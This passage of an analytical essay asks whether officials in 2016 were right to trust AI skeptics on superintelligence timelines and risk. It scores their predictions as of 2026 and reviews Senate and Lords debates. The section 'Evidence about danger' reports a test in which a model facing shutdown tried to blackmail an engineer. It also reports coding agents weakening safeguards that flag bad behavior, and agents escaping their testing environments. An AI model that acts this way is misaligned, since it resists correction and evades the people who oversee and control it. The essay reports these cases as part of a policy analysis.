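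The most serious failure was in how officials used the advice. To conclude from "decades away" that the risk should have "little impact on current policy," they needed to know how likely serious harm was and how long it would take to learn to prevent it. The survey the White House cited estimated the chance of catastrophe, but officials left that estimate out of their report, and the survey's dates could not show how long prevention would take. The White House argued instead that the right policies would be almost the same either way, which is true only of measures that are useful in any case. The Lords offered even less, calling the real risks mundane without estimating the others. An official can reasonably rely on a computer scientist for dates, but has to work out the likelihood of harm and the time needed for prevention, or find someone who has studied them.

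### How large was the risk?

A rough calculation shows what officials could have done with the experts' answers. In Etzioni's poll, 6 of the 80 AAAI fellows, or 7.5 percent, expected superintelligence within 25 years, according to AI Impacts. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent. Treat the first figure as the probability that superintelligence arrives by 2041, and the second as the probability of catastrophe if it does:

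0.075 × 0.05 = 0.00375

That is about 0.4 percent, or 1 chance in 270.

The two numbers cannot strictly be combined. The 7.5 percent is a share of people, each of whom may have been unsure. If the six fellows saw a 60 percent chance of superintelligence by 2041 and the other 74 saw no chance, the average probability is 4.5 percent. If the other 74 saw a 10 percent chance, the average is almost 14 percent. The 5 percent comes from different people and concerns human-level AI arriving at any date. Human-level AI might fall well short of superintelligence, and a catastrophe is probably more likely if superintelligence comes early, because people will have had less time to prepare.

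The result also depends on using the median. The mean answer was 9 percent, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures, and using it raises the result to about 0.7 percent. Grace's team published in May 2017, so an official in October 2016 could not have used either the median or the mean, but could have used the 8 percent average from the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which gives 0.6 percent. All these results come from multiplying guesses together, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

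The calculation also leaves out the 67.5 percent of fellows who expected superintelligence after more than 25 years. Counting their answers in the same way adds 0.675 × 0.05, or about 3.4 percent. On the poll the skeptics preferred, nine-tenths of the risk therefore lay in the period that Etzioni had placed beyond the foreseeable horizon.

A useful way to judge what a 0.4 percent risk would justify is to ask how much a small reduction in it would be worth. Comparing AI to a plane with a 1 in 270 chance of crashing is less useful, because people can choose another plane, while giving up AI would have had serious drawbacks. There were about 320 million Americans in 2016, so a 0.375 percent chance of everyone dying amounts to 1.2 million expected deaths in the United States alone. If the government valued each of those lives at $1 million, a research program that removed one-thousandth of the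 risk would save 1,200 expected lives and be worth $1.2 billion. That equals the NSTC's estimate of all unclassified federal spending on AI research in 2016.

A sensible official might have spent something like 2 percent of the federal AI budget, or $24 million a year, on safety. That would have been about 12 times what MIRI and Bostrom's institute spent together in 2015. The official might also have surveyed researchers regularly and planned what to do when somebody reached one of the NSTC's milestones. None of this would have required slowing AI down. The calculation does not justify spending $1.2 billion on safety, because the few people who had worked on the problem could not have used so much money well, and nobody could show that a given program would remove a thousandth of the risk. It also does not support a ban, because it does not count the losses a ban would cause or show that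 one would work.

An obvious objection is that this kind of arithmetic can justify anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a trillion people if you refuse. Even if you think the threat has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, the expected loss from refusing is a thousand lives, so by this arithmetic you should hand over the wallet. If you object, the stranger can always threaten more people. A government that reasoned this way could be controlled by whoever made the most extravagant claims.

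The reply is that 0.4 percent is not a tiny probability. The stranger's threat works only because the number of victims can grow without limit while the probability is too small for anyone to estimate. The AI calculation counts only people already alive in one country, and its probabilities come from researchers' answers to other people's questions. Governments prepare for floods and epidemics that are no more likely in a given year.

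The objection has some force against individual projects. If a grant has one chance in a million of preventing the catastrophe, its chance of saving everybody is about 4 in a billion, and the grant will still look attractive on the arithmetic. Officials should therefore have asked each applicant for a plausible account of how the work would help. Bostrom's response to the White House, with its four research topics, was a reasonable start on such an account.

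### Timing, danger and policy

Deference looks different depending on the question and the year.

| Date | On timing | On danger | On policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Reasonable | Little expert judgment to follow, and it was not reassuring | Reasonable on regulation, but not on research |
| End of 2020 | Reasonable, if officials asked again | Meant accepting a risk of about 5 percent | Weaker, since useful precautions were cheap |
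| End of 2022 | Reasonable only for a wide range of dates | Meant taking the risk seriously | Not a good reason to wait |

In 2016 it was reasonable for an official to defer to AI researchers on when general AI would arrive. The surveys, the state of the technology and the record of failed predictions all pointed to a wait of decades, and an official had no better source than the people who built the systems. Deference did not justify claiming that general AI was centuries away or probably impossible, because most researchers believed neither. By the end of 2020 the main technical reason to expect a long wait no longer held for text. Researchers might still have said "decades," but an official who relied on an answer from 2016 was using a forecast that predated the most relevant evidence. In late 2022, deferring to researchers meant accepting their whole forecast, including the 10 percent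 chance by 2029 as well as the date of 2060.

Deference on the question of danger is easiest to excuse in the 2016 case, because only one recent survey had asked about catastrophe and just 29 highly cited researchers had answered it. The right response was to say that nobody knew, and to ask researchers. Their answer was public from May 2017, with a median probability of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* shows that the share of researchers who put the probability of such an outcome at 50 percent or more rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022, while the median did not change. An official could still have doubted all these numbers as amateur forecasts, but could not then have cited the same experts as a reason not to worry.

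Governments routinely decide how much to spend on protection against uncertain disasters, and training in computer science does not help much with that decision. Officials did not need to defer to skeptical AI researchers on it. They were right not to regulate AI broadly in 2016, when even Bostrom advised against it, but they had no good argument for leaving research on AI control to a few small charities and whatever the companies chose to do.

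In 2016, the White House hoped to build capacity for long-term risks by dealing with present ones. Littman, Ajunwa and Berger (2021) wrote in *Annotations on the 2016 Report* that many harms from AI were "no longer hypothetical," citing concerns that included bias and privacy. This was a good reason to work harder on present harms, but it also suggested that the White House's plan might not prepare the government for worse ones.

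By the end of 2022, most machine-learning researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. An official who deferred to them on policy would have spent more on it. Britain's 2021 AI strategy had already shown that officials could take the long-term risk seriously on the evidence of the time.

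## How have the skeptics' predictions held up?

By December 2026, enough time had passed to check some of the skeptics' claims to the public and officials. They were mostly right about robots and about how slowly AI would change the wider economy. They were wrong about how long each program would stay limited to one kind of task. Their forecasts that superintelligence was centuries away can't be settled yet, but they look much less likely than they did in 2016. All of these forecasts concern timing, so a skeptic could be wrong about every one and still be right that superintelligence would do no harm.

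| Prediction | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2015: machines that turn evil may be hundreds or thousands of years away | No date | Open, but much less plausible |
| AI100 panel, 2016: every application takes years of focused research | No date | Right in 2016, wrong now for text and code |
| AI100 panel, 2016: self-driving transport will soon be commonplace | "Soon" | Wrong (too optimistic) |
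| Brooks, 2017: no program understands a page of code as well as a first-month student | No date | Right in 2017, wrong now |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with a free choice of pickup point before 2032 | 2032 | Wrong on a plain reading |
| Brooks, 2018: no robot that helps old people with several physical tasks before 2028 | 2028 | Almost certainly right |
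| AAAI fellows, 2016: no superintelligence within 10 years (all 80) | March 2026 | Right |
| AAAI fellows, 2016: no superintelligence within 25 years (74 of 80) | March 2041 | Open |
| Holdren and Smith, 2016: human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years | October 2036 | Open, but too confident |

### Text, code and mathematics

The AI100 panel's claim about years of research was already failing for text when GPT-3 came out in 2020. Ng himself supplied evidence against it three years later in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He told senators that AI was a general purpose technology, like electricity, and listed answering questions, tutoring, brainstorming and copyediting among its uses. One chatbot could do all four without being built separately for each.

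Computer code is a harder test, and Brooks had used a first-month programming student as his measure of how far AI was from an intelligence explosion. OpenAI now tracks how much of its own research its coding agents (programs that write and run code to finish a job) can do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. In October the agents needed no human help on an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. A first-month student would finish hardly any of these tasks. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may not come from better agents, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

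The agents' performance also varied widely by task. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR, an independent testing group, and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

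Brooks (2026) accepts some of this. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he recalled asking ChatGPT for help with a programming job on Apple's chips and getting detailed instructions that used functions which did not exist. He wrote that newer coding assistants do not cause the same sort of grief, and credited them with real progress in a "high impact, but narrow use field." Coding is narrow compared with everything people do, but Good's intelligence explosion would have to start there, since a machine that designs better AI needs to write code and doesn't need manual skills.

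AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everybody. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which he had given only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something similar in 2025, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, called it "pure fantasy."

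Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most other forecasts, but models reached 94 percent by September.

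This is some evidence against the 2016 officials' view that industry leaders were a poor guide. Over these 18 months, someone who allowed up to three times as long as the leaders predicted would have forecast fairly well. But the period is short, and the comparison relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue. Todd was also not a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, though he judged his own forecasts too slow.

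One of his explanations also applies to the skeptics. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20. Scores on a test can therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly. Etzioni had pointed to his institute's contest in 2016, in which no program scored above 60 percent on eighth-grade science. In 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, scored above 90 percent on the multiple-choice questions of an eighth-grade science test.

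### Cars and robots

Brooks's record is the easiest to check. On January 1, 2018, he posted a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and he has marked them every year since. In his most recent review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he settled seven of them early and left 19 open, the first of which fall due in 2030. He deserves credit for this, since few people on either side of the dispute have given their critics so many specific claims to check.

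Brooks worded most of his predictions as "no earlier than" a given year, so he is right whenever a technology is late, as new technology usually is. But the predictions could still have been wrong. In 2018 car companies were promising driverless taxis within a year or two, and Brooks said the taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025. Waymo, Google's taxi company, served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks also said driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. Even if Waymo meets its plan, it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. The AI100 panel, which included Brooks, had written in 2016 that autonomous transportation would soon be commonplace. Its report was therefore too optimistic about cars, although it was too pessimistic about general-purpose software.

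Brooks did worse on the prediction that no driverless taxi service would let passengers freely choose their pickup and drop-off points, even in a limited area, before 2032. Waymo already more or less offers this. Brooks objects that the cars don't really drive themselves. Waymo has staff who take calls from passengers, staff who send instructions to cars that need help, and casual workers who shut doors that customers have left open. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, cars stopped at dark traffic lights and requested human confirmation, the requests piled up, and the cars blocked intersections.

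That is a good point about the technology, and it is useful to anyone who thinks the cars show general competence. But when Brooks marked the prediction about 50 cities, he chose to count services with remote human help, and by that rule the 2032 prediction has already failed.

Brooks's predictions about robots have held up better. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. He says nobody has yet shown a robot that reliably does even one of them. He also doubts the humanoid robots that several companies are promoting, because their makers still control them remotely when they handle objects in live demonstrations, and because they are unsafe to stand near when they walk. His forecasts are best in robotics, where he has experience from co-founding a company that has put 55 million cleaning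 robots into homes.

Brooks admits that he had "no idea" in 2018 that large language models were coming. He does claim one success, his prediction that AI's "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. That is generous, because language models are deep learning on a larger scale. As he explains in the same post, they are built on deep networks with many more layers. He has a stronger claim to success with his prediction that a conversational program able to keep track of a long context would appear in the laboratory no earlier than 2023 and in products in 2025. ChatGPT arrived slightly ahead of that schedule, but few people in 2018 came closer.

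Brooks was also right that invention and deployment move at different speeds. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. But AI sales have grown faster than superforecasters expected. They forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Brooks had written in 2017 that software can spread far faster than machinery.

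### Forecasts that are still open

An early arrival would refute Ng's guess of hundreds or thousands of years, but nobody can confirm the guess for centuries. His reason is easier to check. He said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and cited the weakness of translation software as an example. Language models now translate well, but Ng could fairly reply that the transformer was one of the missing ideas. If so, that idea arrived in 2017, two years after his interview.

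A forecast can also lose most of its credibility before its date arrives. Suppose an official in 2016 gave an 80 percent chance that general AI was centuries away and a 20 percent chance that it was a few decades away. Suppose too that programs like today's had a 5 percent chance of existing by 2026 if the first view was right and a 50 percent chance if the second was. Now that such programs exist, the odds on the second view rise tenfold, from 1:4 to 10:4, which is a probability of about 71 percent. Someone could choose other numbers, but a person who held the first view would have to explain why these programs were nearly as likely under that view as under the second.

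The AAAI fellows whom Etzioni polled in March 2016 were right about the first ten years: superintelligence as Bostrom defined it had not arrived by March 2026. AI agents fail at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, so they are not far beyond the best human brains, regardless of their ability in mathematics. The fellows' longer forecast cannot be confirmed before 2041.

The White House forecast that human-level AI was "very unlikely" by 2036 has ten years left. John Holdren and Megan Smith may yet be right, especially if human-level AI has to include skill at physical work. But "very unlikely" means a probability of perhaps 5 or 10 percent, which looked too low even against the surveys of 2016 and would be hard to defend on the evidence of 2026. The same is true of the committee's claim that general AI was at least decades away, if "decades" means two.

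### Evidence about danger

None of this makes catastrophe likely. A machine that can prove theorems is closer to superintelligence than AlphaGo was, but that ability is not evidence that it would resist correction or that people would fail to control it.

The other evidence is mixed. Etzioni's case for safety depended on people keeping intelligent machines under tight limits, but companies have built agents to work with as little supervision as possible, for commercial reasons. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. LeCun had argued that machines would not try to preserve themselves unless somebody built in the urge. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords described to colleagues an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned it would be shut down tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. EconoTimes also reports that two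 of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior, and that California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments.

Bostrom and Russell had predicted roughly this kind of behavior, and their critics had said it would not arise on its own. This supports the first half of Bostrom's argument. The second half, in which one system gains a lead nobody can overcome, has had no comparable test. The blackmail took place in a scenario researchers had set up to see what the model would do. Brooks had expected annoying machines to come long before dangerous ones, giving people time to adjust. Eighty known escapes fit his expectation quite well, as long as the machines people catch are typical of the rest.

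### Who changed position

The most important changes of mind came in 2023, from two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May and told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Part of his reason was that copies of a digital model can share whatever each one learns, which brains can't do, and he had come to suspect that this made digital learning better. Yoshua Bengio told a Senate subcommittee in July that he and many colleagues had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to a few years or decades.

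Neither had been a campaigning skeptic like Etzioni, so they weren't switching sides, but both had assumed there was plenty of time. Once they stopped believing that, they took the danger more seriously, which suggests that many researchers had been unworried mainly because they thought superintelligence was far off. At the end of May 2023, Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

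LeCun, the third winner, changed his timeline for human-level AI but not his view of its danger. In October 2024 he wrote that it would take several years, if not a decade. That same month, in The Wall Street Journal, he dismissed talk of an existential threat. He has since left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pursue a different approach, because he thinks language models alone cannot reach human-level AI. His position is consistent, since he has always held that engineers would build machines with safe goals, and that argument does not depend on when they build them.

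Etzioni stepped down as head of the Allen Institute in 2022 and later turned to human misuse of AI, founding TrueMedia, a nonprofit that helped people detect faked images and recordings in elections. His earlier list of warning signs can now be used to test his view that action was premature. Driverless taxis are running, with some remote help, and language models pass limited versions of the Turing test. Agents carry out AI research, although people still choose most of the problems. AI doctors are harder to judge. By his own standard, the time to prepare has probably come.

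Brooks has changed less. He still thinks that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer and may or may not be accurate. But he now predicts that companies will have to surround these models with mechanisms "to keep them boxed in," and that the real competition will be over those mechanisms. He is concerned about unreliable software, not a machine trying to escape. Even so, he views research on control much more favorably than he did in 2017, when he compared AI to horses.

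Officials can no longer dismiss fear of superintelligence as an outsiders' concern, because some of the strongest warnings now come from people who build the most capable systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described growing dangers from the pace of progress and asked for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

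### Ng's case to the Senate

Ng has not changed his conclusion. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he also called the warnings a public-relations effort to influence regulation. But his reasons have changed since the Mars remark, and his 2023 statement to the Senate is the best account of them.

In 2015 he had mainly argued that dangerous machines were too distant to work on. In 2023 he wrote that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped" because he could see no plausible path from AI to extinction. He also asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to draw up scenarios for catastrophic risks and estimate the odds of each. He had stopped arguing that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet, and argued instead that the danger was tiny.

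He illustrated the method with a calculation of his own. For AI to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years, he supposed, three things would have to happen:

1. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves killing everybody (less than 0.1 percent).
2. Other leading systems fail to notice and stop it (less than 1 percent).
3. It gains the means to do it, such as control of nuclear weapons (less than 1 percent).

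0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

Ng's figure is 1 chance in 10 million. The median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent, which is 500,000 times as large, though that estimate covers every route to such an outcome, not just the one Ng considered.

Ng's method is sound, but his numbers are questionable. Each probability has to be estimated given that the earlier steps have already happened, and a system able to deceive every other leading AI is presumably also unusually good at obtaining weapons. Other systems might have the same fault, since companies train them in similar ways. If each of Ng's estimates is ten times too low, the result becomes 1 in 10,000. He called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, but he also said he believed the risk was "vanishingly small," which the calculation can't establish.

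Ng's first step also improves on his 2015 argument because it doesn't depend on an evil AI. In his example, someone asks an AI to cut carbon emissions, and it decides to remove the people. This is Bostrom's problem of a badly stated goal. Ng replied that today's systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. Russell's reply to Brooks, that knowing what people want is not a reason to act on it, applies here too.

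Ng also told the senators not to settle the matter by "appealing to authority" and averaging opinions. He thought people, including some AI scientists, overestimate rare disasters. His advice about authority is reasonable, but it applies to the skeptics too, since senators have no more reason to defer to Ng for his eminence than to Hinton. He said that fear benefits large companies that want rules to keep out smaller rivals, nonprofits that need donations, and individuals who earn speaking fees, but he did not mention investors in AI start-ups, of whom he is one.

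### Whom officials cite now

The Senate forum shows that skeptics still have access. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, invited Ng to a series of closed meetings that also included Bengio and Russell. Senators therefore heard both sides from recognized AI researchers, which officials in 2016 had mostly failed to arrange. In their May 2024 roadmap, Schumer and three colleagues asked committees to work out how likely general AI was and how great its risks would be, much as both Ng and his opponents had requested.

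Andrew Ng wanted the government to regulate applications of AI, such as medical software, but not the underlying technology. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 instead set reporting duties for developers according to how much computation they used to train a model. Ng told the Senate that this made as much sense as regulating electric motors by horsepower, because a small motor can also power a dangerous device.

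The change is plainer in Britain. In 2018, the House of Lords committee called AI's real risks far more mundane than superintelligence. On January 8, 2026, the Lords held a short debate on whether advanced AI would stay controllable, after the head of the security service MI5 had raised the subject (Hansard, 2026). Two speakers cited Hinton, and another cited Bengio and Russell. Several quoted AI company executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, whose estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity was given as 10 to 25 percent.

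Only Baroness Bennett, a Green, began from skepticism. She said that many experts saw a lot of hype about general AI, and that a growing number thought language models would never reach it without some kind of body. She named none of these experts, though Brooks or LeCun would have been natural to cite. The debate is a poor sample of opinion in Parliament, because members chose to take part and the campaign group ControlAI had helped at least two of them prepare. It does show which experts are now treated as authorities by people who raise the subject.

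Lord Leong, who replied for the government, said that some experts thought general AI could arrive by 2030 and that nobody could be sure. He pointed to up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems under control. He also said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, an approach Ng had urged on the Senate and Etzioni had proposed in 2017. The skeptics' preferred policy has outlasted their forecasts, but Leong cited neither Ng nor Etzioni, and many companies and officials favor the policy for their own reasons.

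Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave a free pass to the developers of general AI. The question is fair, because under Ng's distinction a model still being tested in a company's data center is only technology, and it becomes a matter for regulators once somebody builds it into a product. The agents in California's lawsuit escaped during testing, before anyone had built them into a product.
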